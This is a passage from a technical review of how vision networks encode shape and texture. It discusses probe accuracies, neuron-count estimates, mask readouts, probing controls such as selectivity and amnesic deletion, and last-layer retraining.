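Hermann and colleagues excluded images made from the same source pictures as the test image. This left each test image with nearly 1,170 candidate neighbours, of which about 67 shared its shape category and about 50 shared its texture category. Chance therefore slightly favoured shape, but the vote of the five nearest neighbours matched the test image's texture far more often than its shape, and not only in the label-trained ResNet-50.

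| ResNet-50 training | Shape only | Texture only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |
| Rotation | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 53.0% |
| Exemplar | 0.3% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 58.6% |
| BigBiGAN | 15.9% | 34.9% | 4.6% | 44.6% |

BigBiGAN, the fourth network, learned without labels by generating images and inferring the codes that would produce them. Its neighbours shared shape far more often than those of the other three. With a readout trained on ImageNet labels, it also had the highest shape match of the four, at 17.7%. The exemplar-trained network was lowest on both measures, with a shape match of 7.5%. Four networks are too few to establish a relationship, but a readout trained on photographs could plausibly depend most on whatever varies most in the activations.

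Shape and texture are much closer in the probe accuracies than in the neighbour test, with shape only about 15 points behind in ResNet-50. But the two tests used different networks and layers. The neighbour test used the later version 2 of ResNet-50 and took activations from the penultimate layer, after the final convolutional stage, while the 66.2% comes from before pooling in a centre-crop network. Pooling may therefore have removed some shape information, which would explain part of the difference. AlexNet allows a closer comparison, since the neighbour test used its last pooling layer. There, shape won the vote for only about a tenth of the images, although a linear probe could classify the shape of more than three quarters of them. So shape is decodable in AlexNet but has little influence on which images lie close together.

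### The BagNet-17 control

High probe accuracy does not show which kind of shape information the probe is using. If 17 × 17 pixel patches were enough to identify the shape category in these images, the probe's success would be weak evidence for anything beyond local contour fragments. Hermann and colleagues tested whether they are enough with BagNet-17, which adds up evidence from patches of this size and ignores their positions. Each patch covers about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image.

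The check was one of a set of learning experiments that involved training whole networks on the cue-conflict images instead of probing frozen ones. Each network learned to name either the shape or the texture, using between 5% and 100% of the 716 training images. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as easily as texture, but BagNet-17 learned texture more easily.

They repeated the test on Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as shape and the small one as texture. The figures are useful because both cues come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, and a perfect classifier could name either without error. AlexNet again did well on shape, which it learned from less data and in less time than texture. BagNet-17 again reached higher accuracy on texture.

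Hermann and colleagues infer that classifying shape in these images requires global features. The result supports a narrower claim, that the shape label is hard to learn from small patches without their positions. Larger pieces of 50 or 100 pixels, such as a whole wheel or a cat's ear and cheek, might be enough, even though they are only part of the object. BagNet-17 did worse on shape than on texture, but it did not necessarily fail on shape altogether.

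This control also differs from the probes in how it handles position. A probe on the unpooled activations has separate weights for each position, so it can learn that cats in this collection tend to have an ear-like contour near the top. The activations may then contain only local fragments, while the probe's weights encode their arrangement. BagNet-17 cannot do this, because it discards position before classifying. The control makes it unlikely that small fragments in any order explain the 77.9%, but fragments at particular positions could still explain it.

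### Newer networks

Among later studies of related questions in newer networks, *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) comes closest to comparing nearest neighbours with probes. Each trial had a reference shape and three candidates, one of which was the same shape, possibly rotated or in a different texture, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The study tested DINOv2 and CLIP, a 2021 network trained to match images with captions, both by choosing the candidate whose representation was most similar to the reference's and with a readout trained for the task on the same representations.

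| Network and method | White shapes on black | Random textures | Random textures and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, similarity | 100% | 42% | 35% |
| DINOv2, trained readout | 97% | 65% | 63% |
| CLIP, similarity | 100% | 48% | 40% |
| CLIP, trained readout | 98% | 73% | 80% |

When the images had no texture, the similarity between network representations was enough to match shapes. With random textures on the shape and the background, matching by similarity fell to little better than guessing, but a trained readout recovered much of the loss. The dissociation that Hermann and colleagues found in ResNet-50 therefore also appears in networks trained without ImageNet labels. The shapes were mostly irregular outlines cut from photographs, with no object category, so the test measures shape matching, not recognition. People and a small network trained from scratch on the task both scored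 100%, considerably higher than even the trained readouts.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses the problem of the probe's training images by training probes on ordinary photographs and testing them on versions in which random textures or colours replaced the originals. Because the probes never trained on the altered images, any probe that had learned to rely on texture would fail on them. The probes only had to decide whether each small patch of the image belonged to the main object or to the background, which is a simpler task than naming a category.

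All 25 vision transformers in the study passed this test to some degree, and for several of them the new textures did not reduce probe accuracy. Probes on untrained networks with random weights did much worse, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. Probe accuracy fell substantially for most of the networks trained on ImageNet labels, but not for the DeiT III family. Shape information about an object's extent therefore seems more robust in many newer networks than the early texture-bias results suggest, though separating an object from its background is a different task from recognizing it.

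As in AlexNet, the best layers were usually in the middle of the network, and accuracy sometimes fell towards the end. Testing a probe only on photographs can be misleading. Probes on early layers did better than chance on photographs but fell to about chance on the altered images, apparently because they had found features that go with foreground objects in photographs but carry little information about shape.

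The study also trained probes directly on the altered images, as Hermann and colleagues had done. For the strongest networks, this hardly improved accuracy on the randomly textured photographs. It greatly improved accuracy on artificial images where the only clue to the foreground was a convex edge, a symmetric outline or a pair of parallel edges. A linear probe can therefore extract those properties from the networks' representations, but the probes trained on photographs used them much less.

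## Counting shape neurons and recovering object outlines from features

Each of Hermann and colleagues' probes predicted one shape category per image. Islam and colleagues estimated how many neurons in a layer encode shape or texture. They also trained small modules to predict an object's mask from frozen features, to test whether its outline could be recovered pixel by pixel.

### How the neuron count works

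The count adapts a technique from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) for estimating how many dimensions of a hidden layer to assign to a concept such as colour. The technique is based on the idea that if a network represents a concept, two images that share the concept should produce related activations. Esser, Rombach and Ommer tested it on coloured handwritten digits, using two networks with 64-dimensional hidden layers. In a network trained to reproduce the images, the technique assigned 12 dimensions to the digit and 19 to the colour. In a network trained to name the digit, it assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour.

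Islam and colleagues took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object categories and a hand-drawn mask for each object. They used style transfer to repaint every photograph in the same five textures. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs from different categories in the same texture. For each neuron, they computed the correlation ρ, over many pairs, between its activations for the two images in a pair.

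Correlation stands in here for mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other. If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, then

MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

Suppose a neuron has ρ = 0.8 across shape pairs and 0.3 across texture pairs. For shape, the bound is −½ ln(0.36) = 0.51 in natural units, or 0.74 bits. For texture, it is −½ ln(0.91) = 0.05, or 0.07 bits. This neuron carries far more information about what shape pairs have in common than about what texture pairs have in common.

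The bound justifies using correlations and ranks individual neurons, but the counts come from the correlations themselves. Islam and colleagues describe adding up ρ over all neurons to get a shape score and a texture score, and using the number of neurons as a baseline score for everything else. A softmax then divides the layer among the three. Taken literally, this can't produce their results. With average correlations of 0.1 and 0.6 in a layer of 2,048 neurons, the scores would be about 205, 1,229 and 2,048, and the exponentials would give practically every neuron to the baseline. The scores must have been averages, which makes the baseline 1. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write the formula that way:

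shape share = exp(ρ_shape) / (exp(ρ_shape) + exp(ρ_texture) + exp(1)).

Averages of 0.1 and 0.6 then give 401 shape neurons, 661 texture neurons and 986 residual ones.

### Counts by network, layer and stage of training

All networks in this table have 2,048 neurons in their last convolutional stage. The BagNets are ResNet-50 variants, and the number in each name is the patch width in pixels.

| Network and training images | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
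|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet-33, ImageNet | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet-17, ImageNet | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

As expected, networks with small receptive fields have fewer shape neurons and more texture neurons, and training on Stylized-ImageNet reverses the balance. It did the same in AlexNet and VGG-16. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the number of shape neurons rose from 729 to 1,119 and the number of texture neurons fell from 1,299 to 870.

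In the early stages of ResNet-50, the training images made almost no difference.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | ImageNet: shape | ImageNet: texture | Stylized-ImageNet: shape | Stylized-ImageNet: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

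In an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the shape share rose from 17.0% in the first layer to 21.7% at the last pooling layer, then fell to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer. Hermann and colleagues' probes also became less accurate on shape in this part of the network. The AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet had no such overall drop, and its shape share was highest, at 26.0%, in that final hidden layer.

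Islam and colleagues also measured 18 snapshots of ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the training set). In stage 5, the share of shape neurons rose and the share of texture neurons fell throughout training. Both changes were faster and larger when the network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet. In stage 4 of the ImageNet-trained network, the number of shape neurons barely grew.

### What a shape neuron is

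The formula converts two averages into shares of a layer without identifying particular neurons, so "349 shape neurons" means that shape pairs received 17.0% of the softmax. Esser and colleagues started from the view that networks spread each concept over many neurons. They used the count to set the sizes of concept-specific factors in a separate network that translates the whole layer.

The softmax also gives every concept a share, whether or not the network represents it. If neither kind of pair produced any correlation, shape and texture would each get 1 / (1 + 1 + e), or 21.2%. That is 434 of the 2,048 neurons, more than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has for shape.

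A share can fall below 21.2% when texture correlations are high, and the way Islam and colleagues built the pairs lowers it further. The two members of a shape pair never have the same texture, so if one has the texture that excites a neuron most, the other has a texture that excites it less. With five equally common textures, a neuron that responds only to texture will have an average correlation of −1/4 across shape pairs.

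The averaged formula can be solved for the average correlations that each network's counts imply. For BagNet-9, these are 0.90 across texture pairs and −0.22 across shape pairs, almost exactly what a network with no shape information would produce, so its 276 shape neurons are the formula's floor. The corresponding values are 0.62 and −0.06 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and 0.23 and 0.34 for the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. If the contributions of shape and texture simply add, shape accounts for roughly 1% of the variance in BagNet-9's neurons, 10% in the ordinary ResNet-50's and 40% in the Stylized-ImageNet network's. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the counts of 276, 349 and 536 greatly understate the differences between the networks.

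Stage 1 has 64 channels, so its 12.5% is 8 channels, which is about the floor the formula gives even for a layer that responds almost entirely to texture. The 12.5% is therefore weak evidence for Islam and colleagues' claim that early layers encode a fair amount of shape.

A weakness of the mutual information bound is that it depends on the distribution of each variable, as Foster and Grassberger (2010) showed in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*. If nearly all pairs of activations are at one point and a few lie far away, the correlation can be close to 1 while the mutual information is close to 0. ResNet-50's final activations are never negative, so they can't be exactly normal, and a channel that is near zero on most images would come closer to this case. Foster and Grassberger recommend replacing values with their ranks, which gives a bound that does not depend on the original distributions.

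Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline score, but expect biases to cancel in comparisons. As a check, they counted texture neurons with network dissection, a 2017 method that tests whether a neuron's strongest responses overlap with labelled regions of images. They found 433 texture neurons in ResNet-152, 499 in ResNet-50 and 623 in BagNet-17, which matches the ranking from their own counts. BagNet-9 ranked lower with network dissection, at 537. The images had no labels for shape concepts, so the check covers only texture.

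A neuron may also respond to both cues. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, which applied the technique to video networks and replaced texture and shape with single-frame appearance and motion-like change. In addition to using the softmax, they tested whether each neuron's correlation for each factor exceeded 0.5. A neuron could therefore count as encoding one factor, both or neither, and some encoded both.

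### The counts and output shape bias in 624 networks

Oliveira and colleagues calculated the counts for 624 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, and compared them with the networks' shape bias on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. They summarized the counts as the number of shape neurons divided by the total number of shape and texture neurons. This ratio ranged from about 35% to 55%, while shape bias ranged from about 10% to 60%.

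The two measures had a correlation of 0.66. That is considerable agreement for measures taken from different sets of images, but it leaves more than half of the variation in either one unexplained. Both also correlated with ImageNet accuracy, at 0.45 for shape bias and 0.57 for the neuron ratio. The most accurate network, an EfficientNet-L2 trained partly on labels that another network generated, also had the highest shape bias, above 60%, without any training aimed at shape.

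The correlation between shape bias and accuracy varied across families of architectures. It was 0.78 among ResNeXt networks, which are related to ResNet, but only 0.22 and not statistically significant among plain vision transformers. Choosing a more accurate network therefore doesn't reliably give a more shape-biased one.

The neuron ratio discards information in the same way as shape bias does. In the formula, the baseline cancels, which leaves

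ratio = 1 / (1 + exp(ρ_texture − ρ_shape)).

The ratio depends only on the difference between the two correlations. A network with correlations of 0.1 for both cues and one with 0.5 for both get a ratio of 50%, although the second network's activations depend much more on each cue.

Oliveira and colleagues also found that networks with more shape neurons had fewer texture neurons, almost one for one (r = −0.91), and concluded that the two kinds of feature compete. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100%, and a fall in texture correlation raises the shape share by itself by making shape pairs less negatively correlated. For a network with no shape information, lowering the texture correlation from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the shape share from 13.4% to 19.4%. Networks may well encode less texture when they encode more shape, but the counts exaggerate how closely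 the two are linked.

### Drawing the mask from frozen features

For the second measurement, Islam and colleagues froze a network and trained a module of one or three convolutional layers on its features. One version of the module marked each pixel as object or background. Another, trained separately, assigned each pixel to a PASCAL category or the background. Both were scored by mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in either, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. A module that marked half of a bird and nothing else would score 50% for the bird.

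Background counts as a class, so a module can score well above zero without finding any objects. If objects fill a quarter of the pixels, labeling every pixel as background scores 75% for background and 0% for objects, a mean of 37.5%. An untrained network is therefore a better baseline than zero.

| ResNet-50 | Mask, 1 layer | Mask, 3 layers | Classes, 1 layer | Classes, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
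| Random weights, frozen | 48.0% | 58.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6% | 79.8% | 50.9% | 61.6% |
| Trained together with the module | 80.2% | 82.2% | 62.7% | 68.1% |

With three trained layers on top, the frozen ImageNet network came within 2.4 points of a network trained specifically to draw masks. Islam and colleagues conclude that the late features of an ImageNet-trained network contain almost all the information needed to draw masks.

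The module accounts for part of the mask score. Two extra layers added 9.2 points for ImageNet features and 10.0 points for random ones. Three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions can combine features from a 7 × 7 block of positions, so the module can compute information about an object's extent that no single position contains. The class scores are harder to attribute to the module, since random features gave about 6% with either module size.

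With one-layer modules trained on single stages of the ImageNet network, the mask score rose from 44.7% at stage 1 to 70.8% at stage 4, and stage 5 added nothing. The class score rose from 4.6% to 33.9% at stage 4 and 50.9% at stage 5. A module trained on stage 4 therefore locates the object about as well as a module can from any single stage, but it often misclassifies the object. Combining all five stages raised the mask score to 77.3%, which suggests that earlier layers keep details of the outline that later ones lose. The stage 1 mask score on its own is weak evidence that early layers learn shape, because it is no better than the score from the untrained network's last stage.

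The mask score also levelled off early in training, reaching 77.1% after 10 of the 90 epochs and 79.4% at the end. Islam and colleagues report the earlier score as 97% of the final one. The untrained baseline was 58.0%, so about 89% of the improvement came in the first 10 epochs, which still supports their conclusion that most of this learning happens early.

### Masks from shape-biased networks

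Among the ResNet-50s compared, the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet has the highest shape bias and the most shape neurons. Its features gave worse masks on photographs but better masks on stylized versions of the test images.

| Training images | Mask, photographs | Classes, photographs | Mask, stylized | Classes, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8% | 61.6% | 45.7% | 8.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4% | 53.7% | 60.3% | 26.4% |
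| Both, then ImageNet alone | 77.8% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 9.0% |

The mask score on photographs is a poor measure of how much shape a network encodes, because a module can find a cat's silhouette by marking the areas with fur texture. When style transfer replaced the texture, the ImageNet network's mask score fell by 34 points and the Stylized-ImageNet network's by 16. Style transfer also made the images unfamiliar to the ImageNet network, so the loss of texture may not explain its whole drop. Still, the shape-biased network's worse masks on photographs don't show that it encodes less shape.

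Islam and colleagues also show a stylized image that the Stylized-ImageNet network correctly classified as a bird. A one-layer module recovered only part of the bird's outline from the network's features, and another labeled only some of the bird's pixels "bird". In their conference slides, they conclude that shape-biased models "do not encode global object shape". One image and one-layer modules are too little evidence for that conclusion. The example shows that a network can classify an object correctly even when a simple readout can't recover its full silhouette. This would happen if a beak and the edge of a wing were enough to identify a bird.

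The silhouette is also an imperfect proxy for global shape. A module can produce a complete mask by classifying each small region separately, without relating the head to the tail. Conversely, a network could encode an animal's proportions too coarsely for a precise mask. The shape pairs used to count neurons have a different problem, because the images in each pair share the background, the object's position and its internal contours as well as its silhouette. The two methods therefore measure different things, although both are described as measuring shape.

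Islam and colleagues connected the neuron counts to outline recovery by ranking neurons by the mutual information bound and training modules on only the top-ranked ones. For the ImageNet network, the texture neurons gave better masks and class labels than the shape neurons, while for the Stylized-ImageNet network the shape neurons did better. This is the clearest sign that the ranking picks out neurons with different roles.

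Removing neurons from modules that were already trained gave less consistent results. In the Stylized-ImageNet network, removing the top 300 shape neurons lowered the class score from 53.7% to 25.8%, and removing the top 300 texture neurons lowered it to 27.9%. The mask score fell further without the texture neurons (to 55.0%) than without the shape neurons (to 58.6%). In the ImageNet network, the mask score fell further without the shape neurons (to 61.6%) than without the texture neurons (to 66.3%). The falls in the two networks' mask scores aren't comparable, because the ImageNet network's score started from 70.6%, the one-layer figure, and the Stylized-ImageNet network's from 76.4%, the three-layer figure. All of these tests removed neurons from the segmentation module's input, so they don't show which neurons the network's own readout uses to choose a class.

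### Mask tests on newer networks

Later work on vision transformers controls for more of the shortcuts available to a mask readout. Because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* compared its probes with one that had only each patch's position. It also simulated a model that receives a perfect division of the image into textures and picks the foreground by simple properties such as a region's area and its overlap with the centre. The paper's probes judged each patch separately, so they could not combine neighbouring positions as a three-layer module can. Several of the networks still kept their accuracy on randomly textured images, unlike Islam and colleagues' ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

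Other researchers ask whether a representation records which patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) separates this information from a patch's other features by comparing patches that look identical but belong to different objects, so neither texture nor local contour can tell them apart. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) probes for the same information in DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, using pairs of patches from photographs with a mask for each object. Distant patches can belong to the same object only if it is large, so the analysis removes the effect of object size before measuring the effect of distance. The paper argues that information about which patches belong together has a limited spatial range.

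## What a successful probe proves

If a probe can identify the shape in most cue-conflict images, concluding that the network has learned shape still requires three claims: the information comes from the network's activations and not from the probe's own learning, training put it there, and the network's decisions depend on it. Burgert and colleagues summarize earlier work on image networks as finding that deeper layers contain shape features but don't use them consistently in classification. This disputes only the third claim. The other two also need evidence, and many of the methods for testing them come from research on language models.

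### Whether the probe does the work itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves its input, including tasks that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags carry no linguistic information, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

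selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorize random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. This supports using linear probes for shape, although even the unrestricted linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right.

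Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps with both tasks. Differences of a few points in shape accuracy between two layers of an image network could have the same kind of cause.

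Critics accept the need for a baseline but dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A representation that clearly identifies each word can make random tags easy to learn, so selectivity partly measures the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to this concern.

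Control tasks are not straightforward to apply to images. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. One solution is to randomize labels according to whatever feature the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predicted which hidden states from a language model's reasoning would recover a correct answer. Early states did so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled control.

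The closest equivalent for cue-conflict images would give each of the 160 shape photographs a random label and use that label for every stylized version of the photograph. If Hermann and colleagues split their data as the test-set sizes suggest, three quarters of the test images used a shape photograph from the training set. A probe that recognized all of those photographs and guessed on the rest would score 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.0625, or 76.6%. Their shape probes reached 77.9% for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, so neither average rules out a large contribution from memorized photographs.

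A probe that recognizes a photograph after style transfer has changed its texture must be using information about the photograph's layout. But it might only be matching one cat's outline at one place in the image, which is much less than recognizing the shape of cats in general. Measuring accuracy only on test images whose shapes come from photographs the probe wasn't trained on would distinguish the two.

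### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can also succeed because the architecture passes on information from the image, even if the network has learned nothing. Belinkov describes several language studies in which probes trained on networks with random weights decoded a significant amount of information. He recommends no single baseline, but these results suggest that chance is a poor one.

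In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how well linear probes decode shape and texture from untrained networks. One dataset contained Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, with random rotations and five positions. In an untrained AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer decoded both the large letter (shape) and the small one (texture) with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before pooling and slightly lower after it.

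A probe can identify letters from a network with random weights because a random filter still responds differently to a vertical stroke and a horizontal one. Hundreds of such filters together give different letters different patterns of activation, and the probe learns which patterns go with which letter.

Their second dataset combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In the untrained networks, colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify images by one feature while the other two varied independently. The trained feature became more decodable unless it was already at ceiling. The other two became less decodable, but decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance.

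The shape information a probe decodes may therefore have already been present in the untrained network and only been reduced by training. We can't tell this apart from learned shape using probe accuracy on the trained network alone, but we can by comparing it with accuracy on the untrained network. The 6.25% chance rate is too low a baseline for judging accuracies on cue-conflict images.

A probe on an untrained AlexNet would probably score lower on cue-conflict images than on Navon figures, because two photographs of cats differ far more than two copies of the same letter. Probes on untrained networks did poorly in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, which gives some support for this, though the task was different.

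In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, every feature became less decodable through the fully connected layers. The loss of decodable shape in these layers of a trained AlexNet may therefore come partly from the architecture, though Hermann and Lampinen used much narrower fully connected layers than usual. Training seems to matter for texture, which became more decodable through these layers in the ImageNet-trained network.

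### Which features training favours

Photographs usually contain several cues that predict the class, so Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images where two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks always represented one feature much better than the other. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less favoured feature sometimes became less decodable than it was before training, as shape did in AlexNet when colour also predicted the label.

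Shape beat texture in these experiments, whereas ImageNet-trained networks rely more on texture in their decisions. The images showed synthetic shapes with clean outlines and no backgrounds, so the ranking may not hold for photographs. Still, the result makes it harder to explain texture bias by saying that texture is generally easier for convolutional networks.

In another experiment, decodability was a better guide to what the network used. A small network received 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which required a nonlinear computation, like checking whether two units agree in the earlier example. The network relied more on the easy feature once it predicted the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature did so 90% of the time.

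Probes could decode the easy feature even when it didn't predict the label at all. They could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. A successful probe is therefore stronger evidence of learning when the property takes several steps to compute. Global shape may be such a property, but an object's position or the orientation of its edges probably is not.

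### Removing a property from the representation

A network may not use information in its representation to make a decision, even if training put the information there. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately and its accuracy doesn't depend on what the network does next. He describes a 2021 study in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data where a linguistic property didn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. Lovering and colleagues, however, found that the ease with which a probe could extract a property was correlated with predictions consistent with that property.

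A more direct test removes the property and checks whether the decisions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context. Their method trains a linear probe and then deletes the direction that the probe relied on. For a probe with a single weight vector w, it replaces the representation z with

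z′ = z − ((w · z) / (w · w)) w,

so that w · z′ = 0. Another probe might find the same property along a different direction, so the method trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the deletion until probes do no better than always guessing the commonest label.

Deleting directions can damage a network no matter what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

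| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

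The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but deleting that information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deletion. The third row is hard to interpret because deleting 738 random directions hurt word prediction almost as much as deleting the chosen ones.

The phrase result also depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they deleted the phrase information, compared with 57.5% after random deletion. A property can therefore be irrelevant in one setting and slightly useful in another. The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer.

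The same thing happens in the two-feature network from the beginning of this report, whose readout adds s (±1 for shape) and t (±3 for texture). Deleting the shape direction, (1, 0), changes none of the network's cue-conflict answers, but it removes the only cue in a textureless image.

The result also depends on which images are used to train the probe. In this example, shape and texture always agree in ordinary photographs, so a probe trained on them to name the shape would learn a direction proportional to (1, 3). Deleting that direction changes the image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture from (1, −3) to (1.8, −0.6). The readout's sum rises from −2 to +1.2, and the answer changes from "elephant" to "cat". The attempt to delete shape would therefore delete mostly texture and raise the network's shape bias from 0% to 100%.

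Deleting a property from a network can also delete properties correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the correct value of the deleted property and retraining the later layers. If performance recovers, the loss of the property itself can account for the damage. Performance largely recovered for part of speech but not for grammatical relations. Deleting only one direction is an even weaker test, since the network may encode the property elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

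Among the experiments on image networks described so far, Islam and colleagues' removal of shape neurons came closest, but it tested only segmentation modules. A related intervention changes the image instead of the activations. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tried this on models that take both images and text. Adding random noise to cue-conflict images, which mostly destroys texture, raised shape bias to as much as 89.5%. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%.

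Moderate changes to the images raised accuracy on one cue and lowered it on the other, so these models could use shape information that texture had been overriding. Stronger changes destroyed one cue altogether. The experiment doesn't show where in the network the cues compete, because a change to the image affects every layer.

### Retraining only the readout

Freezing the hidden layers and training a new readout on different images directly tests whether the bias lies in the readout. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) developed this into a method for networks that rely on misleading cues.

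"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" tested networks on photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the background matched the bird 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on them got 73.8% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. Accuracy on grey was 94% even when every training image had a matching background. The network had good features for the birds, but the background outweighed them in its decisions. In the main benchmark, retraining the last layer on a small set with all four combinations equally common raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%.

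These networks were first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may not have learned the bird features from the misleading images. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without this earlier training. Exceptions occurred when the misleading cue was perfectly reliable and much simpler than the real one, for example when a handwritten digit in one half of the image predicted whether the other half showed a car or a truck. These exceptions fit Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can suppress a useful feature.

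To study texture bias, Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on Stylized-ImageNet, either alone or combined with ImageNet. They compared the resulting networks with ones in which every layer was trained on the same images.

| Images for the hidden layers | Images for the readout | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
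| ImageNet | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Training a new readout on unchanged features raised shape bias by 12.6 points, though the network still followed texture about twice as often as shape. Training every layer on stylized images raised shape bias by 60 points, so the readout alone produced about a fifth of the full effect. When training used both datasets, the readout alone produced 9.2 of the 13.3 points, or roughly 70% of a much smaller total effect.

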